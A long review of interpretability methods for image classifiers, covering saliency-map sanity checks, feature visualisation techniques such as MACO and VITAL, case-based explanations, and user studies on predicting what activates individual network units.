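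Binder and colleagues found that one common measure of similarity between maps is lowest when the maps are unrelated noise, so a method that drew random dots would do extremely well on the randomisation test. Plain gradients in deep networks are quite noisy, which may partly explain why they pass. Randomising from the output downwards also leaves the lower layers intact at first. If those layers ignore the surface of a lake in an image, no weights above them can make it affect the output, so a faithful map should leave it blank both before and after the upper layers are randomised.

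Binder and colleagues also ran an occlusion test, which blurs parts of the image and checks whether the score falls most when the blurred parts are those the map highlights most strongly. Guided Backprop clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, almost reversing the ranking from 2018. But partly blurred photographs are unlike anything in the training data, so this test is flawed too, and neither test can show which method is most faithful.

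These objections do not justify judging maps by eye. Binder and colleagues accept that a good map should depend on the weights, and dispute only how well the randomisation test measures this. The test is still useful for catching methods whose maps do not depend on the network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that every method it tested that leaves gradients unmodified during backpropagation responded to randomised weights. DeepLIFT, which COLE uses for some networks, was one of them. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified two methods whose maps had shown the outline of the input, and the outline then largely disappeared when the weights were random. Researchers still run the test on newer designs, as *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) does for its own maps.

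### Building an image for a unit

Feature visualisation uses the same kind of gradient repeatedly. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) set out the basic method, activation maximisation. It searches for the image *x* that maximises a unit's activation, *a*(*x*), while keeping the image's overall strength, ‖*x*‖, fixed. Without that limit, increasing the contrast could often be enough to raise the activation.

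The program starts with random pixels and calculates how a small change to each would affect the activation. It changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation, rescales the image to the fixed strength and repeats until the activation barely rises. Erhan and colleagues tried this on small networks trained on handwritten digits and on patches of natural images 12 pixels wide. Nine random starts usually led to roughly the same picture, which surprised them because a unit several layers up could easily have had many separate peaks. The pictures also mostly activated the unit they were made for and not its neighbours.

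The same procedure works for a whole class. Simonyan and colleagues maximised the class score before softmax, because the probability after softmax can also rise when the scores of other classes fall.

On large photograph classifiers, the basic method mostly produces noise. *Feature Visualization* describes the results as full of fine, meaningless patterns to which the network nevertheless responds strongly. Researchers therefore add a regulariser, *R*(*x*), which gives a high value to images that look unnatural, and maximise

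*a*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*)

where the researcher chooses λ. Suppose that a noisy image has an activation of 50 and a penalty of 40, and a smooth one has an activation of 20 and a penalty of 2. With λ at 0.5, the noisy image wins by 30 to 19. With λ at 1, the smooth image wins by 18 to 10. The network is identical in both cases, so the difference between the two pictures comes entirely from the researcher's choice.

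Some regularisers penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image after each step, which suppresses noise but also real edges. Other methods shift, rotate and resize the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. *Feature Visualization* combined random changes with a different representation of the image that made broad patterns easier to form than fine ones, and ran 2,560 steps for each picture.

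The strongest regularisers use a second network that has learned what photographs look like. They produce the most realistic pictures, but a viewer cannot tell which details come from which network. If a unit responds only to a curved orange edge, the second network might extend the edge into a convincing beak. Weaker regularisers also supply some of the smoothness and colour that make a picture readable.

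Unlike natural exemplars, optimisation can separate what activates a unit from what merely tends to appear alongside it. If a unit's exemplars all show birds on branches, it might respond to the birds, the branches or both, and a synthetic image can help to show which. But a synthetic image normally shows only one extreme case. For the dog-fur unit that also responded to a spoon, the first picture in *Feature Visualization* seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with eyes. Some pictures lacked eyes, but only when the program had to produce several different ones.

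### Visualisations unrelated to normal processing

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a unit's visualisation can be unrelated to its response to photographs. They gave GoogLeNet a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images, and connected it to a new unit. This unit copies an existing feather unit when the input is a photograph and an existing doughnut unit when it is synthetic. Optimisation starts from noise and produces synthetic-looking images at every step, so it follows only the doughnut unit's gradient. The visualisation shows a doughnut, although in photographs the new unit responds to feathers, not doughnuts. Doing this to every unit in the last layer lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

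Their other method needs no classifier. Synthetic images usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does, so the researchers added components that stay at zero until the activation exceeds the natural range. In another network, this made the visualisations of all 512 units in a layer almost identical without changing the network's accuracy. Both methods require access to the network. A company could use them to hide something from an auditor, but Geirhos and colleagues doubt this is likely and present the methods mainly to show what is possible.

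Geirhos and colleagues then tested the unmodified GoogLeNet. If a visualisation of the cat class explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the layers as photographs of cats do. They measured this on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualisations scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, and their scores rose only in the last third.

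Some difference in the earliest layers is harmless, since a synthetic image need not have natural colours and edges. The mismatch in the middle layers is more of a problem, because those layers are supposed to detect parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues ran this check on units in the last layer, where the correct class is known, so it gives less direct evidence about units further inside the network, which researchers often use visualisations to study.

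They also proved a limit on what a maximally activating image can reveal. Suppose a unit's activation always lies between 0 and 1, and a user has the images that produce 0 and 1. If the user guesses 0.5 for every other image, the guess is never wrong by more than 0.5. No way of interpreting the two images can guarantee a smaller error, even if the user knows that the unit belongs to a neural network. For any unit, there is another with the same two extreme images that responds very differently to some image in between. Full guarantees are possible only for very simple functions, such as a straight line with a single input.

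This is a worst-case result, and real units may behave more regularly than the theorem requires. Geirhos and colleagues still recommend using visualisations to suggest ideas about a unit, but not to confirm those ideas, and always together with other evidence such as natural exemplars. They add that exemplars can also be manipulated, so the combination may still be unreliable.

### MACO

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that the 2017 method fails on newer networks, however many random changes it applies to the image. They traced this failure to fine patterns. Any image is a sum of waves, some broad and some very fine, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (which determines where its crests fall). For a vision transformer, a more recent design than GoogLeNet, the method produced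 images with much stronger fine waves than real photographs have.

Their method, MACO, fixes the magnitudes and lets the program change only the phases. The fixed magnitudes, *r*, are averages over a large set of real photographs. The program looks for the phases φ that maximise the average of

*a*(τ(*F*⁻¹(*r* e^(*i*φ))))

where *F*⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image and τ is a random crop with a little added noise. Psychological experiments have found that people recognise objects mainly from the phases, so the program still controls most of what makes a picture recognisable. There is no λ to choose. MACO also averages the gradients from all the steps to find the parts of the image that mattered most, and makes the rest transparent.

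Fel and colleagues compared the methods on three newer networks. MACO's images were closer to real photographs of the same class, and other classifiers recognised them more often. For one of the networks, an older classifier correctly labelled 90% of the MACO images, compared with 20% of those from the 2017 method. A test with people also favoured MACO.

The images that activated the network most were less natural. When Fel and colleagues removed the transparency, the crops and the noise, the average class score rose from 5.1 to 11.7, but the images became less like real photographs. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic image does not necessarily explain a network well. If a network relies on an unnatural fine pattern, fixing the magnitudes at natural values may keep that pattern out of the visualisation.

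### Methods since 2025

MACO's pictures often repeat the same pattern across the image. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, attribute this to maximising activation, since a picture covered in ears activates an ear detector more than a picture of one dog. VITAL instead makes the generated image's activations resemble those of real reference images. For each channel, it sorts the activations from all positions and compares them with the sorted activations of the references. If an ear channel is strongly active at two positions in a typical dog photograph, an image that strongly activates it at fifty positions will match badly.

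For units inside the network, VITAL also weights the activations by their estimated relevance to the unit. Without this step, a picture for a unit that detects beaks might include grass, because grass is common in photographs of birds. VITAL takes about 40 seconds to make a picture for a class, and MACO takes 23 to 28.

VITAL should do better than earlier methods on a check like the one by Geirhos and colleagues, but partly because it optimises for similar activations. Its visualisations are also less independent of real images, which removes some of what made synthetic images useful, because the references for a unit inside the network are the patches of real images that activate it most.

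Much of the recent work visualises features found by a sparse autoencoder instead of single units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once, in the hope that each will have one meaning. *SALVE* (2025) makes pictures of these features with the older penalties and random changes. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO to picture the group of units that contributed to a particular prediction, which brings feature visualisation closer to explaining a decision. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) extends optimisation to the features inside networks that generate images.

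Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, no longer look for a single best image. Their method draws a range of images with probabilities proportional to

*p*(*x*) e^(β*s*(*x*))

where *p*(*x*) is how likely the image is among natural images, *s*(*x*) is how strongly it activates the feature, and β sets the balance between the two. Suppose there are only two possible images. One has an activation of 3, and the other has an activation of 1 but is ten times as common. When β is 1, the program draws the first image 42% of the time. When β is 2, it does so 85% of the time.

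Zhou and colleagues also criticise natural exemplars chosen by a cut-off. Strong activations are rare, so most of the images above the cut-off are only just above it, and a small change to the cut-off can replace many of them. They confirmed this in a simple simulation, and applied their own method to features from DINOv3, a recent vision model.

In practice, *p*(*x*) comes from a diffusion model, a network trained to generate realistic images. This brings back the problem with the strongest regularisers.

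## Level of abstraction and the reader each explanation assumes

An explanation can be abstract because people can't easily recognise what it shows, or because it doesn't describe a particular component of the network. A training photograph of a House Wren is abstract only in the second sense, since anyone can see that it shows a bird. A feature visualisation does describe a particular component, but it is usually harder to recognise.

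### Two senses of abstraction

"Abstract" can describe either the image an explanation shows or its account of the network. A patch of barred brown texture with no bird in it is an abstract image because people never come across such a thing in ordinary life. An account of the network is abstract if it leaves out most of the steps between the input and the output.

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for explaining information-processing systems, which help make the second meaning precise. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) summarises them. Computational theory describes the system's goal as a transformation of inputs into outputs. The level of representations and algorithms describes how the system represents those inputs and outputs and what procedure it follows. Implementation describes the hardware or software that carries out the procedure. For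 example, a cash register adds up prices (computational theory) by storing digits and carrying tens (representation and algorithm), using metal wheels or a chip (implementation).

A case-based explanation stays close to computational theory. It shows which inputs the network groups together, but all it shows about representations is that the activations of these inputs are close. It does not show what the activations represent or how the network gets from them to a label. A saliency map also relates input to output, but only for one photograph. Feature visualisation belongs to the middle level, representation and algorithm, because it shows what a unit detects. It does not show the algorithm that combines hundreds of units into a label.

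A lower-level explanation is not always better. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* points out that, without some interpretation, researchers can only describe a network's representations as lists of numbers and its algorithm as the whole calculation. That account would be complete but useless to a birder. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) uses Marr's levels to match techniques to people, because different people ask different questions about the same system. A Merlin user wants to know whether to believe "House Wren", while a developer may want to know which units confuse the two species. A feature visualisation might help the developer but not the user.

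### What the reader must supply

The table compares the three explanations when someone uses them to understand a single prediction.

| | Case-based explanation | Saliency map | Feature visualisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Which past instances does the network treat as similar to this input? | Which parts of this input most affected the score? | What activates this unit most strongly? |
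| Object shown | Real instances, usually with labels | A heatmap over the input | A synthetic image |
| What the reader must infer | Which shared features made the cases similar, and whether those features produced the label | What it was about the marked part that mattered | What the picture depicts, whether the unit was active for this input, and how it affected the label |
| Knowledge needed | Enough about the subject to compare the cases | The subject, and what the colours measure | What units and layers are, and how the image was made |
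| What is left out | The features used and the calculation | The property detected in each part | The current input, the other units and weaker responses |

Understanding an explanation by cases requires little knowledge of machine learning, but it may require a lot of knowledge about the subject. Keane and Kenny list several conditions for explaining a network this way. The network must be reasonably accurate, and the search for cases must reflect what the network learned. The cases must also relate to the input in a fairly simple way, and the user must have enough expertise to see how. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, object that methods based on examples or prototypes often assume this expertise. They test with handwritten digits in Kannada, a script from southern India. Someone who can't read Kannada can see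 that two digits differ in the curve of a stroke, but can't tell whether the curve makes them different numbers.

Researchers who study single units rarely expect lay people to read their explanations. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), which describes units with combinations of named concepts, states that such explanations are for people who build or analyse the model. For its user study, however, it recruited 100 participants through the online platform Prolific.

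### The argument from human thinking

The usual argument that cases suit non-experts comes from psychology. In Eleanor Rosch's theory of categories, people classify a thing by comparing it with a mental prototype, a typical member of the category. In exemplar theory, they compare it with many remembered members instead. A penguin is unlike the average bird but very similar to other penguins, so exemplar theory explains more easily why people call it a bird.

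Exemplar and prototype theories both have critics. *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology* (2018) reports Rosch's objection that people can hardly store every example they meet, and later doubts about whether a mind that only stored examples could generalise. The philosopher Edouard Machery regards the two theories as complementary. Under either theory, people compare new things with familiar ones, and a row of similar cases lets them do so.

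Experienced professionals also reason from cases. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, cite research on firefighters who do this. Doctors compare patients with "illness scripts", mental pictures of how a disease typically presents. Keane and Kenny, whose survey found few adequate user tests, accept only that experts sometimes reason this way.

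Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, extend the argument to tabular data, such as loan applications with columns for income, debt and age. The usual explanation is a list of features, each with an importance score. Karolczak and Stefanowski argue that weighing up this list takes slow, deliberate thought, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 2, and that non-experts who find this too demanding fall back on uncritical snap judgements. Comparing a case with a prototype uses System 1, which is fast and intuitive. If the case and prototype clearly don't match, the surprise should prompt the user to think harder.

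Whole cases work less well as explanations for tabular data than for photographs, because a person can take in a photograph at a glance but has to read a row of 500 columns one entry at a time. Karolczak and Stefanowski therefore favour prototypical parts, small groups of features with limits on their values. For example, a part might describe a home of at least 250 square metres, built in 2020 or later and within two kilometres of the city centre, which people could recognise as "luxury property".

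They also make a geometric argument for prototypes, which show where real data lie. Feature importance shows which variables matter, and counterfactuals show what change would alter the label, but a counterfactual may describe something that does not exist, such as a ten-year-old with a PhD. If an input is far from every prototype, the model's prediction may be little more than a guess. Showing the distance to the nearest prototype could therefore help users notice the error when a bird classifier labels a teapot as a wren.

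All this is a proposal rather than a finding. Few neural networks can learn prototypical parts from tabular data, and most of those few serve narrow purposes. Karolczak and Stefanowski acknowledge that the claimed cognitive benefits are largely unproven in applied, high-stress settings.

### From thinking with examples to inferring a network's reasons

Even if people think with examples, they may not be able to work out a network's reasons from examples. Theories of categorisation describe how people group things by their own sense of similarity, whereas a Merlin user has to reconstruct groupings made by a system that may use different features. *Totally Looks Like* (2018) collected pairs of images that people find alike, including a person whose hair resembles a spider's legs, and found that distances between networks' activations often failed to reproduce these judgements. *Wrapper Boxes*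 (2023) suggests adjusting a network's representations to match human judgements of similarity more closely. This could make the network less accurate, although the evidence the paper cites suggests otherwise.

Professional precedents also include reasons, which a retrieved photograph lacks. Schank and Leake (1989) proposed that people explain new situations by remembering old explanations and adapting them. Their program stored the reasoning behind each explanation for reuse. An earlier court judgment similarly gives the reasons for the decision, and a medical case study describes the findings that led to the diagnosis. A training photograph comes with only the label "House Wren", so the user has to supply the reasons.

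People tend to project their own beliefs onto a neural network. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) asked participants to predict an image classifier's labels. Their predictions matched its output more often when the classifier was right than when it was wrong, as one would expect if people assume that the network classifies images as they would. The method tested, Bayesian Teaching, simulates a learner and selects training examples that would lead that learner to the classifier's actual output. These examples made participants' predictions more accurate. Examples can therefore correct people's assumptions, but these were selected for that purpose, whereas ordinary retrieval returns the most similar cases.

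Ordinary nearest neighbours can also help people predict whether a classifier is right. In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) showed participants labelled images from two classes and asked whether a classifier would label each one correctly. Participants predicted better when they also saw the image's nearest neighbours according to the network. However, the neighbours also seemed to change how some participants classified the image themselves. This is a serious drawback for a birder checking an identification, who needs to judge the bird independently of the network.

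Rouder and Ratcliff (2006) found that people rely on remembered examples when items are distinct, but on rules when items are easy to confuse. The two wren species are easy to confuse, and an experienced birder tells them apart by a rule about the eyebrow. Explaining a prediction with a row of photographs may therefore be least natural when the prediction most needs checking.

Karolczak and Stefanowski hope that a mismatch will prompt closer thought, but this also depends on how the program chooses the cases. A nearest-neighbour search selects the photographs most similar to the input, so it tends to leave out those whose differences would alert the user. When Merlin calls a Marsh Wren a House Wren, the closest House Wren photographs will probably be the ones that look most like a Marsh Wren.

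### Features that occur together

The strongest argument for feature visualisation is that it can help show what causes a unit to activate. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with dogs. A dog's eyes nearly always appear in a dog's face, so a unit that detects only eyes and a unit that detects whole faces may have the same natural exemplars. Optimisation can separate them, because changing the pixels where the ears would be does not affect an eye detector's activation, so maximising that activation does not require drawing ears.

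In three real examples from *Feature Visualization*, the natural exemplars suggest that the units detect baseballs, animal faces and clouds, while the synthetic images suggest that they detect stripes, snouts and fluffiness. Lee (2022), in lecture slides on these methods, likewise says it is hard to tell from the exemplars whether a network relies on a baseball's shape, colour or stitching.

Natural exemplars have the advantage of variety. A researcher can look at images that activate a unit weakly or moderately as well as those that activate it most, and might find a cartoon eye with no face around it. Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether people gain causal insight from synthetic images and found no clear advantage over natural exemplars.

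The same problem affects explanations of decisions. The main objection to case-based explanation is that a row of House Wren images does not show whether the network matched them by plumage, pose or background.

Dodge (2022), in *Position: The Case Against Case-Based Explanation*, adds that case-based explanations leave out the decision boundary, the line in the space of possible inputs where the label changes. Suppose a model labels everyone with a score above 50 as high risk. A neighbour ten points away from someone who scores 90 must have the same label, but a neighbour ten points away from someone who scores 55 may not. Dodge considers case-based explanation sound only if the model classifies by nearest neighbours or something similar. For other models, the cases give context for a decision but don't justify it, and may even contradict it. In an earlier project on predicting reoffending,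 Dodge and colleagues found that for 16% of test cases, fewer than half of the people with identical features had the label that the explanation was meant to support.

Dodge's standard is demanding, and a user who wants a reason to look again does not need proof. Contradictory neighbours might be a useful warning for that user. But the objection does apply to a display that presents three agreeing photographs as the reason for a label.

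### Typical cases and exceptions

People also generalise too readily from typical examples. If every prototype of a House Wren shows a bird on a branch, a user may conclude that the network's prediction depends on the branch. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo therefore proposed also showing *criticisms*, which are instances that the prototypes represent badly.

Their program, MMD-critic, uses a function *k*(*a*, *b*) that measures how similar two instances are. It first picks prototypes whose overall distribution is as close as possible to that of the whole dataset. It then calculates, for each instance *x*,

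*f*(*x*) = average of *k*(*x*, *d*) over the dataset − average of *k*(*x*, *p*) over the prototypes

and picks criticisms where *f* is furthest from zero, with an extra term that keeps them different from one another. Suppose a dataset has 100 photographs of wrens, 30 in reeds, 30 on fences, 30 on branches and 10 in snow. To keep the arithmetic simple, let *k* be 1 for two photographs with the same setting and 0 otherwise. If the program may choose three prototypes, it takes one each from the reeds, fences and branches. For a photograph in reeds, *f* is 0.30 − 0.33 = −0.03. For one in snow, it is 0.10 − 0 = 0.10, so the program chooses a snow photograph as the first criticism. The user can now see that the class includes birds in snow.

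For photographs of two dog breeds, the criticisms included a black-and-white picture and pictures of dogs in motion or in costumes. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo also ran a small pilot in which participants saw six groups of animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and assigned a new photograph to one of them. Participants were right 87.5% of the time with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone, 55% with randomly chosen photographs and 56% with a hundred photographs per group. They took 1.37 minutes per question with prototypes and criticisms, compared with 1.04 minutes with prototypes alone.

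Only four people took part, and their scores varied widely, so the difference between 87.5% and 75% could easily be due to chance. Jitkrittum (2017), presenting the work to a journal club, listed the number of participants among the open questions. A reviewer for NIPS, the conference that published the paper, pointed out that randomly chosen criticisms might have worked just as well. In addition, the participants were learning to recognise groups of animals rather than to predict what a classifier will do.

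MMD-critic summarises a dataset and does not explain a network's decisions, although its users can easily confuse the two. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) applied it to the aeroplanes in CIFAR-10 and found that many criticisms had white backgrounds. The survey reasonably concludes that most planes in the dataset are in the sky, but then infers in a caption that the sky is important for the plane. A classifier might rely on the sky, but these photographs cannot show that it does, because a classifier that used only the shape of the wings could have learned from the same data.

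### Contrasting cases and matching parts

Defenders of case-based explanation can answer the main objection by giving the reader more information. They can, for example, add a case with a different label, such as the nearest unlike neighbour. *EUCA* (2021), a guide to designing explanations for end users, distinguishes similar examples, which resemble the input whatever their label, from typical and counterfactual ones. It suggests showing a counterfactual example as a pair of instances with the contrasting features highlighted, or as a gradual change from one to the other. If a House Wren and a Marsh Wren are shown side by side, both in reeds, the reeds cannot account for the different labels. However, real photographs differ in many ways, so a single pair seldom isolates one feature.

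Another option is to mark the matching parts, as Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023) do in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*. They use a saliency map of the new photograph to find the position that mattered most. Their program compares the activations there with those at positions in the 50 nearest training photographs, ignoring positions that contributed little to the neighbour's own classification. It then draws boxes around the two parts that match best, and can repeat this for other parts.

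In one example, a network labels a leopard as a cheetah, and the boxes match the leopard's spots and body parts to those of cheetahs. In another, it labels a zebra as a fence. The boxes fall on blue background and grass, which suggests that the network had learned to associate them with fences. Without the boxes, most people would look for a similarity between the zebra's stripes and the fence's bars.

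The boxes are only as reliable as the saliency map behind them. To check whether the marked regions mattered, Kenny and colleagues covered parts of the training photographs, trained the networks further and measured their accuracy. On birds, accuracy was 46% when they covered the regions that one method marked as important and 62% when they covered random regions. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the figures were 66% and 68%. The marked regions clearly mattered for birds, but the evidence is much weaker for everyday photographs.

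Ford and Keane instead look for training images that are typical of the predicted class in the regions that matter to the network, so that a wrongly labelled digit will look out of place beside them. Compared with ordinary nearest neighbours, their cases were further from the new image (an average distance of 6.87 instead of 4.92) and closer to the median image of the class (4.14 instead of 5.55). This restores the mismatch between the new image and the cases, which nearest-neighbour search tends to remove. But the formula ranks the cases by comparing them with the median image, not the new one, so they show what the network's label normally looks like more than why this image received it.

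### Predictions about readers

Experiments can test these arguments. If people without training in machine learning struggle mainly because the pictures are unfamiliar, they should do worse than specialists with feature visualisations but about as well as specialists with natural exemplars. If synthetic images isolate causes in a way that people can use, people should predict a unit's response to a partly covered image more accurately from synthetic images than from natural exemplars.

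When used to explain a whole decision, similar cases should help lay people more with familiar categories such as dogs and cars than with wrens or Kannada digits. They should also help an experienced birder who doesn't know what an activation is. If the main weakness of cases is that they don't show which shared feature mattered, showing contrasting cases and marking the relevant parts should work better than showing similar cases alone, especially when the network is wrong. If people respond mostly to overall resemblance, similar cases alone should make them more likely to accept a wrong label when those cases look like the input.

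## Experiments on predicting what activates a single unit

Borowski and colleagues ran the first experiments on how well people can predict the activations of units inside a network. They included natural exemplars only as a baseline for judging feature visualisations, and were surprised when the exemplars helped people more. Later experiments tested more people, other networks and harder questions. Synthetic images have not helped people more than natural exemplars in any direct comparison, but people understand units less well than the first scores suggested.

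### Choosing between two photographs

Each question concerned one channel of GoogLeNet. The participant saw nine reference images that activate the channel very strongly and nine from the opposite extreme. Two new photographs, one from each extreme, appeared between them, and the participant had to pick the one that strongly activates the channel. The computer then showed the correct answer. In some blocks of questions the reference images were photographs, and in others they were synthetic images from the 2017 method.

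The first experiment tested ten participants, all already familiar with this type of network, on 45 channels. They were right 92% of the time with natural exemplars and 82% with synthetic images. Without reference images, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. They also gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster with natural exemplars than with synthetic images, and felt more confident in those answers.

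The second experiment had 23 participants, covered 80 channels and varied the number of reference images. With the same display as before, accuracy was 91% with natural exemplars and 72% with synthetic images. With only one strongly activating image, it was 73% and 64%. Accuracy was higher with natural exemplars in all four displays. But accuracy with synthetic images was ten percentage points lower than in the first experiment, which had different participants and mostly different channels, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

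Researchers who publish feature visualisations tend to show the clearest ones, which could make the method look better than it is. To check this, Borowski and colleagues included nine channels that people had picked for their clear images. Participants did only slightly better on these than on randomly chosen channels. The difference was significant when both types of image were combined (p = .035), but not for either type separately.

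One objection is that the test favours natural exemplars, because participants match photographs with photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to know how a unit behaves on real images. That is a good answer for Merlin users, who submit photographs of real birds. However, a participant can match a dog with other dogs without knowing which part of the dog activates the channel.

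The participants' comments also suggest that some correct answers required little understanding. A few said they looked for the photograph that resembled the weakly activating images and then chose the other one. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that people had found the right answer. For one channel, four of the ten participants in the first experiment were right with synthetic images and nine with natural exemplars. For another channel, the numbers were reversed.

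No question included a label or required judging whether GoogLeNet had classified anything correctly, so the results apply to explanations of units, not of decisions.

### Lay participants and specialists

Thirteen of the 23 people in the second experiment were lay participants. Borowski and colleagues told them that the strongly activating images were the "favourite images" of a computer program, and asked them which of the two photographs would be another favourite. The other ten knew about convolutional networks, and most also knew about feature visualisation. The two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly (p = .44).

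The lay group showed no sign of falling further behind the specialists with synthetic images than with photographs (p = .53). The gap should have been wider with synthetic images if unfamiliar pictures were the main obstacle.

A p-value of .44 means that if the groups were equally good on average, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 44% of the time. This doesn't show that the groups were equally good, because an experiment with so few people could easily have missed a real difference. For synthetic images in the nine-image display, the published error bars imply that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. The margin of error on the difference between groups of 13 and 10 people is then about 8 points in either direction. Averaging over all the displays should narrow the margin somewhat, but the experiment could still have missed a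 gap of several points.

To show that two groups are about equally good, researchers would decide how large a gap matters and then recruit enough people to rule out a gap that large. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 85 people in each group, assuming the same variation between individuals.

The experiment better supports a more modest conclusion, that people can do this task well without training in machine learning. Crowdworkers also did it well in later, much larger experiments. But the researchers had already done the parts that need such training. They chose the unit, generated or found the images, and explained them to participants as a program's favourites. Participants only had to compare images, and there is little reason to expect a machine-learning researcher to be better at that.

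### Covering part of a photograph

In 2021 Zimmermann and colleagues tested the claim that synthetic images show what causes a unit to activate. A person who has identified the cause should be able to predict how covering part of a photograph changes the activation. The researchers therefore took photographs that strongly activate a channel of GoogLeNet and made two copies of each, one with a plain square placed where it reduced the activation most and one with the square placed where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more.

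The study involved 323 crowdworkers and two experts, who were the paper's first authors. The main comparison had five conditions, with 50 crowdworkers in each:

- nine synthetic images
- nine natural exemplars
- five natural exemplars and four synthetic images
- nine natural exemplars, blurred everywhere except the patch that mattered most
- no reference images

Crowdworkers were right 60% of the time without reference images, about 67% with synthetic ones, and between 66% and 67% in the other three conditions. The two experts did only 1 to 6 percentage points better, which makes it unlikely that the crowdworkers scored poorly because they misunderstood the task or weren't trying.

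People could beat chance without reference images because the photographs contain clues. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less hidden gives 63% accuracy, and so does always choosing the copy in which the square covers the plainer area. People who saw the synthetic images therefore did only about 4 percentage points better than rules that use no information about the channel.

For a synthetic image to give someone causal insight, it must isolate what activates the unit, and the person must be able to recognise what has been isolated. The experiment tests both conditions together. Whether or not the synthetic images isolated the cause, participants who saw them were no better at predicting the effect of covering part of an image than those who saw ordinary photographs. The blurred exemplars showed which part of each photograph was important, much as a saliency map would,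 but they also gave no clear advantage.

Given the error bars, synthetic images could be up to about 5 points better or worse than natural exemplars. The squares were also all the same size, as Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge, so one might cover both an eye and part of the muzzle. This makes the task a poor test of the finest distinctions, such as between an eye detector and a face detector, where synthetic images are supposed to help most.

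Accuracy also varied between channels. One channel that apparently responded to a yellow and black pattern was easy, but for most channels people were at or just above chance. They tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation. Visualising a well-chosen unit may therefore help a researcher learn what causes it to activate, but the results do not support relying on feature visualisation to do this for units in general.

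### Nine networks and less extreme photographs

GoogLeNet dates from 2014, and newer networks might have been easier to understand. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the two-photograph choice task for 767 units from nine networks. The networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and two were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. More than 1,900 crowdworkers took part.

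In every network, natural exemplars helped people more than synthetic images did, and accuracy with natural exemplars was about 80%. None of the newer networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, and the most recent designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, were somewhat harder. Synthetic images worked much better for a network trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input than for an ordinary network of the same design, but they still helped much less than natural exemplars.

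The high scores depended on easy photographs. In the original experiments, the strongly activating photograph was always among the top 110 out of 50,000. For two of the nine networks, the 2023 study kept the same reference images but also used less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. That is roughly the 500th strongest out of 50,000, which is still a very strong response.

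Even this small change sharply reduced accuracy. With synthetic images, accuracy dropped close to chance, and the researchers did not test harder versions with those images. With natural exemplars, they also tested the 95th and 85th percentiles, and accuracy fell further. The units that people understood best in the easy version were not reliably the ones they understood best in the hard version.

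The harder task would be unfair if a unit responded to different things at different strengths. For example, nine pictures of dog fur would not help anyone predict a moderate response to spoons. Zimmermann and colleagues counter that the activations tapered off smoothly, without a separate peak for the strongest responses. This makes the problem less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a smooth distribution can still contain several kinds of image.

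In either case, the fall shows a weakness in explaining a unit by its most extreme images. A user's photograph of a wren will activate most units only weakly or moderately, and the extreme images explain those responses worst. The result also fits the proof by Geirhos and colleagues that a unit's extreme images cannot guarantee good predictions about the images in between.

### Testing MACO with people

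The synthetic images in all these experiments came from the 2017 method or an adaptation of it. Fel and colleagues tested their newer method, MACO, with a version of the covered-photograph task. They recruited 191 people online in September 2023 and excluded 17 who did significantly worse than chance, leaving 174 for the analysis. Each person saw either MACO images with the unimportant parts made transparent, MACO images without transparency, images from the 2017 method, or no reference images. The questions covered two convolutional networks and a vision transformer.

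Both versions of MACO beat the 2017 method, which was not significantly better than having no images. Fel and colleagues report that, compared with having no images, MACO multiplied the odds of a correct answer (the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) by about 2.5 without transparency and by 2.0 with it. This would raise an accuracy of 60% to about 79% or 75%, respectively. The difference between the two versions was not significant.

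So better synthetic images can help people, and not every method performs as poorly as the 2017 one. But the units in this experiment were all in the output layer, where each one stands for a class such as peacock, broccoli or cowboy boot. A participant who recognised a peacock in the MACO image only had to choose the photograph in which more of the peacock was visible. Units deeper inside a network do not stand for named classes like these, so the result may not apply to them.

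The experiment also did not test natural exemplars. A few photographs of peacocks might have worked just as well, so the results do not show whether MACO closes the gap that Borowski and colleagues found.

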